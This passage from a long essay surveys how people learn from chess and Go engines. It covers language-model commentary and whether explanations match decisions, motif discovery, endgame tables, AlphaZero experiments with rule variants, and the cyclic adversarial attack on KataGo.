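For the bishop's detour, a tool can confirm that a pawn on h6 attacks a bishop on g5, and that the queen sacrifice is good with the pawn on h6 and bad with it on h7. It can't confirm that provoking the pawn is the main idea. Hebbar and colleagues measured whether commentary includes the important ideas by comparing it with expert annotations of 125 positions. The best system covered 60.9% of the experts' ideas. GPT-5.4 covered about 44% with or without tools, so getting the facts right did not help it choose which ones matter.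 This test can't be used for machine-only knowledge, because no expert has written the annotations.

### Do the explanations match the decision?

An explanation can be true without being the reason for the move. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested how much explanations reveal about the move they are meant to justify. GPT-4.1-mini solved endgame puzzles and explained its moves. Parfenova removed the names of moves from the explanations and asked other language models to guess which move GPT-4.1-mini had chosen. On 50 puzzles, with three styles of explanation for each, their first guess was right this often:

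| Information given | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and explanation without move names | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Without the move names, the explanations added almost nothing. The explanations may have been empty, but the readers were also poor at chess and often failed to return a usable move. A grandmaster might work out 9.Bg5 from "provoke a weakness in front of the king before sacrificing the queen". But that would show only that the explanation fits the move, because a commentator who saw the move first could have written the same sentence.

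Bhaskar and colleagues also tested whether QUEEN simply copies the move that Leela's network prefers and then invents a reason. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time, so it wasn't just copying. But this doesn't show that its stated reasons produced its choice. In a published example, QUEEN names its move in the opening lines, before giving most of its reasons, so the later text can't have influenced that choice. The disagreement also means that QUEEN often explains its own move instead of Leela's, which is a drawback for someone who wants to learn what Leela knows.

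A stronger test would change the stated reason for a move and see whether the program's choice changes. If the stated reason for 9.Bg5 is that White's bishop later attacks along an open diagonal, researchers could block that diagonal and check whether the program still prefers the move. They could also alter the activations that seem to represent the idea, as Jenner and colleagues did for look-ahead, and see whether the move and the explanation change together.

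### Answering "Why not my move?"

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) presents BinProp, a method that compares two moves. BinProp uses Stockfish to generate several continuations after the better move and several after the alternative. It then looks for a motif, which is a short piece of code that returns true or false for any position. The motif should usually be true after the better move and false after the alternative. A language model turns the chosen motifs into English.

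The difficulty is avoiding irrelevant differences. After 9.Bg5 h6 10.Be3, Black has a pawn on h6, and after 9.Be3 the pawn may still be on h7. "Black has a pawn on h6" separates the two groups but doesn't explain the advantage. Press and Golubev therefore also test motifs on continuations that start with the better move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. If White provokes h6 and then loses the advantage, the pawn is still on h6, so this motif would fail the test.

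A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups of positions. Motifs that Anthropic's Fable 5 gave when simply asked for them scored 3.1% on average, mostly because they described details of particular boards. Motifs that Fable 5 found through BinProp scored 29.6%, a large improvement, although most of them still generalise poorly.

Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with the simpler ones and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%, so the players may have had no real preference.

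BinProp also tends to miss rare ideas. It first compares 100,000 winning positions with 100,000 losing ones, and keeps only the motifs that are more common in the winning set by over one percentage point. A motif that appeared in 0.8% of winning positions and in no losing ones would be perfectly reliable on this sample, but BinProp would reject it. The idea behind 9.Bg5 could easily be this rare. Press and Golubev also say they don't test whether a motif matches the engine's internal reasoning, so BinProp may give a good reason to prefer 9.Bg5 that had nothing to do with AlphaZero's choice.

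### Do explanations help people play?

Cui and colleagues tested explanations by having people use them. A language model received a tree of Stockfish's best moves against up to three replies at each turn and wrote a description of the plan. Thirty university students then played puzzles with no description, with one from a chess book, or with one from the model. The scores below are again estimated chances of winning:

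| Description | Against the engine's main line | Against the most damaging of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| From the book | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| From the language model | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| Perfect play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both descriptions helped, but the differences between them were small and the students' scores varied a lot. The second column matters because an opponent doesn't have to follow the expected line. If a description of the bishop's detour covers only 9...h6, White has no plan when Black ignores the bishop.

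Against the most damaging replies, the students did slightly better with the book's descriptions, while o3 did slightly better with the language model's. This is a reason to be cautious about using language models as stand-ins for human learners, which the agentic interpretability proposal suggests as one way to make evaluation easier.

The students used each description only in the puzzle it described. The experiment therefore shows that English can communicate a plan, but not that the students learned a concept.

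### Fitting the lesson to the learner

Bhaskar and colleagues describe the Maia networks as models that predict the moves of human players at a given skill level. A tutor could use such a model to estimate what a learner already knows. Suppose it predicts that players rated 1,400 will almost always choose 9.Be3 and almost never find the later queen sacrifice, while many players rated 2,400 will find the sacrifice once the pawn is on h6. The tutor could then teach the weaker players how to attack a king with weakened pawn cover, and the stronger ones how to provoke that weakness in advance.

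But a model that predicts a player's moves doesn't necessarily predict what they can learn. Vygotsky's theory concerns what people can do with help, while ordinary games mostly record what they do without it. If hardly anyone plays 9.Bg5, a model of human play will give the move a low probability at every level. That suggests the idea is unfamiliar, but it doesn't show who is ready to learn it. Two players with the same rating may also have different weaknesses, so a tutor would need to update its estimate from the learner's own answers, as in the agentic proposal.

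Only 25 students in Cui's study reported a rating, so each group was small and the results by playing strength are suggestive at most. Against the most damaging replies, the language model's descriptions raised scores by 0.057 for players rated up to 800, 0.093 for those rated 801 to 1,300, and 0.028 for those rated above 1,300. The middle group may have known enough to follow the descriptions while still having much to gain.

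Current commentary systems adapt more to the game than to the reader. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes LLAMIA, which writes a paragraph when features such as king safety change abruptly and a single clause when a move is routine. GPT-5, by comparison, wrote two or three sentences about every move. LLAMIA also receives the players' ratings, but the reader may be much weaker or stronger than the players.

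### Knowledge that may resist translation

All these methods assume that someone can express a program's knowledge in terms a person can use. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the biologist Matthew Carter doubts that this will always be possible. He writes mainly about scientific discoveries by AI but uses chess engines as an early example. Players trust an engine because it is stronger than they are, even when its moves make no sense to them. Carter expects AI systems to form concepts that don't correspond to human ones, especially if they work mostly with one another, and thinks people may have to accept some loss of understanding to get major discoveries.

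Carter's comparison with chess shows that people will rely on results they can't explain, but those results may still have explanations. Go professionals learned the engines' corner patterns, and people can explain much of the bishop's detour in ordinary chess terms. Carter himself treats understanding as a matter of degree. He points out that millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin although scientists don't fully know how it works. He wants research groups to build a "translation layer" between human and AI science, including systems that specialise in explaining findings.

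A translation may also lose something important. In most of Cui's tests, language models played better with the engine's tree of moves than with an English description of it. QUEEN plays worse than the Leela network it draws on. Better writing or training might close these gaps, so the gaps don't show that the missing knowledge can't be translated.

Some of a program's knowledge may be calculation, which no explanation can replace. However well a program explained 9.Bg5, the player would still have to work out whether the queen sacrifice is sound in each new position.

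## What can human skill and large-scale experiments find together?

A player who understands an idea still has to learn when it works, and an experiment can help. The player chooses a strategy question worth asking, and an engine plays thousands of games to answer it. The engine can play more games in a week than a person plays in a lifetime. The player then looks for a rule that explains the results and that other people could use.

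Researchers have proposed versions of this since the 1980s. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) describes a project to find concepts in complete tables of chess endgames and teach them to experts. Michie and Hayes-Michie were most interested in problems they called ultra-complex, for which people have no effective concepts of their own. Nunn (1993), a grandmaster who works with such tables, writes that one way people can use them is to discover general rules. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues had AlphaZero play thousands of games to answer "what if" questions about the rules of chess.

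### A worked example

Sadler and Regan found that AlphaZero often advances a rook's pawn towards the enemy king. To learn when this is a good idea, a player could collect positions in which White can either advance the pawn or make a solid alternative move. An engine would then play both sides to the end of the game twice from each position, once after the pawn advance and once after the alternative.

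Suppose every game ends in a win or a loss, and White wins 50% of games after the alternative and 52% after the advance. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the engine has to play

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / (0.52 − 0.50)² ≈ 9,800

games after each move, or about 19,600 in total. A difference of one percentage point would take four times as many. Draws reduce the number because they make the results less variable. If 60% of games are draws and the scores are still 50% and 52%, about 3,900 games after each move are enough.

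A game of 150 moves, counting each side's moves separately, takes two and a half minutes at one second per move. A hundred computers could play 19,600 such games in about eight hours. At one minute per move, they would need about 20 days.

The games also have to differ from one another. AlphaZero tends to repeat the same moves from the same position, so Tomašev and colleagues made it choose the first 20 moves of each game partly at random. Many starting positions are better for a question about strategy, because games from the same position tend to have similar results. Suppose the engine played 100 games from each of 98 positions, and results from the same position had a correlation of 0.1. By the formula used earlier for players who answer several puzzles, those 9,800 games would give only as much information about the average result as 900 independent games.

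An average score of 52% doesn't give the player a rule for when to play the advance. The player might guess that it works when pawns block the centre, because Black then can't counterattack there. Suppose the advance scores 56% in blocked positions and 48% in open ones, while the alternative scores 50% in both. With equal numbers of each kind, the advance averages 52%, but its effect is +6 points in blocked positions and −2 in open ones, a gap of 8 points. Detecting that gap takes about 1,220 games for each move in each kind of position, or about 4,900 in all. Testing the right guess therefore takes only a quarter as many games as answering the original question, and the result is more useful.

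A player who tests enough guesses will find one that seems right by chance. With 20 useless guesses, each tested independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The player should therefore look for a rule in one set of games and test it on new positions.

Using existing games as evidence takes less work than running new experiments. Sturman (1996) used a database of over 350,000 games to compare the strength of bishops and knights in various endgames, and checked the results against claims that the world champion José Raúl Capablanca had made in 1921. But players choose which pieces to keep, so if stronger players keep bishops more often, bishops will score well even if they are no better than knights. The experiment with the rook's pawn avoids this problem because the same engine plays both sides and the player decides which move it starts with.

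### Does the answer hold for weaker players?

A score of 52% between two copies of an engine measures an advantage for players of that engine's strength. Tomašev and colleagues found that White scored 51.8% in ordinary chess when AlphaZero had one second per move, but only 50.8% when it had a minute. White's advantage also shrank with more time in all nine variants they tested. If both players were perfect, two reasonable moves would usually lead to the same result and so have the same score.

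Advancing the rook's pawn could benefit people more than it benefits the engine, because human opponents defend less accurately. The benefit could also disappear if the attacker doesn't know how to continue. More games between engines would give a more precise estimate of the benefit for engines, but they wouldn't show which of these happens among people.

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a table of every position with king and queen against king and rook, an endgame that the side with the queen normally wins. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* recalls that top players at a tournament in New Jersey, including the American grandmaster Walter Browne, said this was easy, then failed repeatedly against the computer's perfect defence. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a theoretically won position can still be very hard for a grandmaster to win.

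The player could repeat the experiment with the Maia networks, which imitate people at a given level. If the advance also scores better between simulated players rated 1,500, the rule is more likely to help real players. Someone would still need to teach the rule to some players and compare their results with those of others, since Maia imitates people who may never have heard of it.

### Learning from perfect play

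For positions with only a few pieces, a program can calculate the result exactly instead of estimating it from a sample of games. It builds an endgame table by starting with every checkmate and working backwards. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. Any position the program can't label either way is a draw.

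One such table, Thompson's, showed that two bishops win against a knight even when the side with the knight sets up a particular formation that players and chess books had thought would hold. The table that Michie and Hayes-Michie used for this endgame has about 121 million entries, including illegal positions. It contains every answer but doesn't explain how to win.

A. J. Roycroft, whom the researchers' report calls the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied this endgame, and the researchers later tested him on it. He could not master all of it but achieved what their report calls "at least partial mastery". He also divided a winning line of maximum length into five phases, a kind of description other players could learn from. His case is evidence that an expert can learn something from perfect play, though he was only one person and the endgame was his speciality.

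Michie and Hayes-Michie then chose what they considered a harder endgame, queen against two bishops. They sent 13 grandmasters a single winning line of 71 moves and asked them to identify phases, principles or patterns and, if they wished, name them. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to publish their comments. To the researchers, the grandmasters seemed awed by the complexity, but some may have been too busy to answer a difficult request that came by post. A single line is also a poor basis for a rule, because it doesn't show what would happen if either side played differently.

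The same project tried to automate the search for concepts, with a person approving and naming them. A program called CIGOL had to learn which positions with a king and rook against a king were illegal, given only the squares the pieces stood on. In the first example White's king was on c4 and Black's on d5, and in the second they were on c5 and d6. Both positions are illegal because the kings are next to each other.

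CIGOL first proposed that a position is always illegal if White's king is on the c-file, Black's is on the d-file and the rook is on h1. The user rejected this rule. CIGOL then proposed a relation between the kings' rows that held for 4 and 5 and for 5 and 6, and the user named it "adjacent".

The user already knew this concept and could easily judge the proposals. In an endgame that nobody understands, a person would need a table to check whether a proposed rule was correct, and would still have to decide whether the rule was simple enough to remember and useful during a game.

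Nunn describes doing this kind of work by hand. Besides looking for general rules, a researcher can use tables to correct old analysis, explore an endgame interactively and reduce simple positions to a form people can memorise. He gives a key role to mutual zugzwangs, positions in which each side would be better off if the other had to move. They are useful to know because a player can aim to reach one when it is the opponent's turn.

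Nunn expects the rules to apply widely but not universally. For example, under an old rule, players should put their rooks behind passed pawns (pawns that no opposing pawn can stop). ChessBase's *Müller* explains that the rule is still valid in many cases, but that Nunn warns against following it too automatically. Nunn also names recurring themes and mistakes, such as "Hesitation Checks" and "Promoting Too Soon", which makes them easier to remember.

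Nunn (2013) used new tables covering positions with up to seven pieces to check a classic book on rook endings. He found that counter-intuitive ideas are relatively common in endings with a rook and two pawns against a rook and one pawn. Simple rules are therefore of limited use in these endings, even when the correct result of every position is known.

### What would chess be like with different rules?

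A new version of chess has no expert games to study. Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants, each with one main rule change. Kramnik, one of the researchers, had publicly championed the variant that bans castling. For each variant and for ordinary chess, AlphaZero played 10,000 games at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move.

Banning castling could have encouraged attacks by leaving kings exposed, or made players more cautious because an attacker's own king would also be in danger. AlphaZero's games without castling had fewer draws than its ordinary games, which favours the first possibility.

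The researchers also estimated how much each piece is worth. They used the difference in the number of each type of piece to predict the result of a game:

predicted result = tanh(w₀ + w₁ × pawns + w₂ × knights + w₃ × bishops + w₄ × rooks + w₅ × queens)

The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and +1. After finding the weights that made the predictions most accurate, they divided each by the weight of a pawn. Results for ordinary chess and four of the variants were:

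| Rules | White's score, 1 second per move | White's score, 1 minute per move | Knight, in pawns | Rook, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 51.8% | 50.8% | 3.05 | 5.63 |
| No castling | 53.3% | 51.3% | 2.97 | 5.02 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 53.0% | 51.1% | 2.95 | 4.76 |
| Torpedo (pawns may always move two squares) | 56.8% | 54.0% | 2.25 | 3.58 |
| Pawns may also move sideways | 52.8% | 50.5% | 1.80 | 2.99 |

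A person can use these values immediately. For example, trading a knight for two pawns is roughly even when pawns can move sideways, although it usually loses material in ordinary chess. The values for ordinary chess are close to the ones beginners learn, which is a reason to trust the method for the other rules.

Small differences in the slower games are less reliable. For example, White scored 0.5 points more without castling than in ordinary chess. If 80% of the games were draws, 1,000 games under each set of rules would give that difference a standard error of about one point, which is too large to show that the difference is real. The evidence for the 1.5-point difference in the faster games is much stronger.

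Some results needed a person to interpret them. Kramnik concluded from AlphaZero's games that counting stalemate as a win has only a minor effect, since the weaker side can almost always defend without relying on stalemate. Under this rule, 37.2% of decisive games ended in stalemate, but AlphaZero often chose stalemate in positions where it could have given checkmate, because both counted as wins. In another variant, where players may capture their own pieces, AlphaZero sometimes captured its own queen. Most of these captures were unnecessary and came in games it was already winning, where it had no incentive to win quickly.

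Kramnik also helped to explain why AlphaZero's openings were more varied without castling. The researchers estimated from the entropy of AlphaZero's move probabilities that, after White advances the king's pawn two squares, there are about 40 times as many plausible continuations without castling as with it. In ordinary chess, AlphaZero strongly preferred the Berlin defence, whose main line depends on White castling. But two of the four training runs described earlier preferred a different reply to the Ruy Lopez, so part of the difference may come from chance in training rather than the change in rules.

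Tomašev and colleagues suggest that what is hard for AlphaZero to calculate may also be hard for people, but say that this needs testing. The first tournament without castling, held in Chennai in January 2020, offers a little evidence, since 89% of the games had a winner. But the players were new to these positions, so inexperience may explain some of the decisive games, and the draw rate could rise as players learn to defend.

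### The attack on KataGo

Researchers have also used large numbers of games to look for weaknesses in the strongest Go programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained programs to beat KataGo, and how these programs discovered what is now called the cyclic attack. The paper also describes how one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack by hand.

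In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker first builds a small group and lures the program into surrounding it with a closed loop of stones. The attacker then surrounds the loop. The program fails to respond in time, and the attacker captures the whole loop. In a game against a custom version of KataGo, the attacker had the frame of the loop in place by move 41, loosely surrounded it by move 133 and captured it by move 237.

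The Go expert beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Even top professionals normally lose to the programs at that setting. He also won 14 of 15 games against the custom version of KataGo, which was then the strongest program available on the KGS Go Server, and beat it after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

This is one of the clearest cases of a person learning a strategy from a program. The expert used it in new games, against several opponents and without help, so the strategy meets the definition of a concept. But he was one of the researchers and knew the attack well, so his success doesn't show how easily other players could learn it.

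The strategy exploits a fault in the programs and is probably of little use against people. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes the positions inside the loops as easy for a human to play correctly. People therefore had knowledge about defending a loop that KataGo lacked, which is H−M in the notation of the AlphaZero studies.

KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training, but this did not remove the weakness. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against a version from December 2023 that used 4,096 visits per move. The developer added more positions in February 2024, but a new attacker that aimed for larger loops still won 56% of its games against the version from May 2024, even though KataGo was using 65,536 visits. These win rates are lower than those of the original attack, so the extra training did make the attack harder.

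The attack also reveals a risk for strategy experiments. If a researcher had tested whether such loops are safe by having KataGo play both sides, perhaps neither copy would have tried to capture the loop. Ten thousand games would then have given a precise but wrong answer, and more games would not have helped. Researchers can check for this problem by training a second program to exploit the strategy or by asking a strong player to try.

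### Does a human partner still help?

In the 1990s and 2000s, people could improve on an engine's moves. Engines of the time gave White an advantage of about one pawn in the Berlin defence, but Kramnik thought Black's position was better than that and prepared the defence for his world championship match against Kasparov in 2000. Modern engines evaluate most of the resulting positions as equal. In a 2005 tournament that Carter describes, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers.

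Carter claims that a human partner "added nothing" after AlphaZero, but he cites no experiment comparing an engine alone with the same engine and a human partner. The claim is still plausible for most games. If an engine is far stronger than a person, the person will usually be wrong when the two disagree, and could help only by recognising the rare exceptions.

Correspondence chess seems like a good place to look for such exceptions, because players have days to think and may use engines. But both opponents are then human–engine teams, so a player's success shows only that some people add more to their engines than others do, or have better computers. Most top-level games also end in draws, which makes a small advantage hard to detect. Suppose a team plays an engine working alone, and wins 1.5% of the games, loses 0.5% and draws the rest. The team wins three times as often as it loses, but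 a test at the 5% significance level would need about 1,560 games to have an 80% chance of detecting its advantage.

People may still be needed to produce understanding, even if they can no longer improve an engine's moves. AlphaZero played the games without castling, but people chose the rule change and judged whether the resulting game was interesting. Roycroft could divide a winning line into phases that someone else might learn, even though he could not improve on perfect play. Partnerships like these should be judged by whether other players do better after learning what they found. A slightly weaker engine that runs faster may be a better partner than the strongest one, because people can use it to play more games and answer more questions.

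Mathematicians divide work with programs in a similar way in 2026. People choose problems and judge which results matter, while programs help to find proofs. Results are arriving faster than people can check and digest them. When someone writes a proof in a formal language, another program can check every step, and that check doesn't depend on a sample of games or the strength of a player. But a correct proof can still be too long or complicated for mathematicians to learn much from. Someone has to find the main idea and explain where else it applies, much as Nunn turns millions of endgame positions into a few rules.
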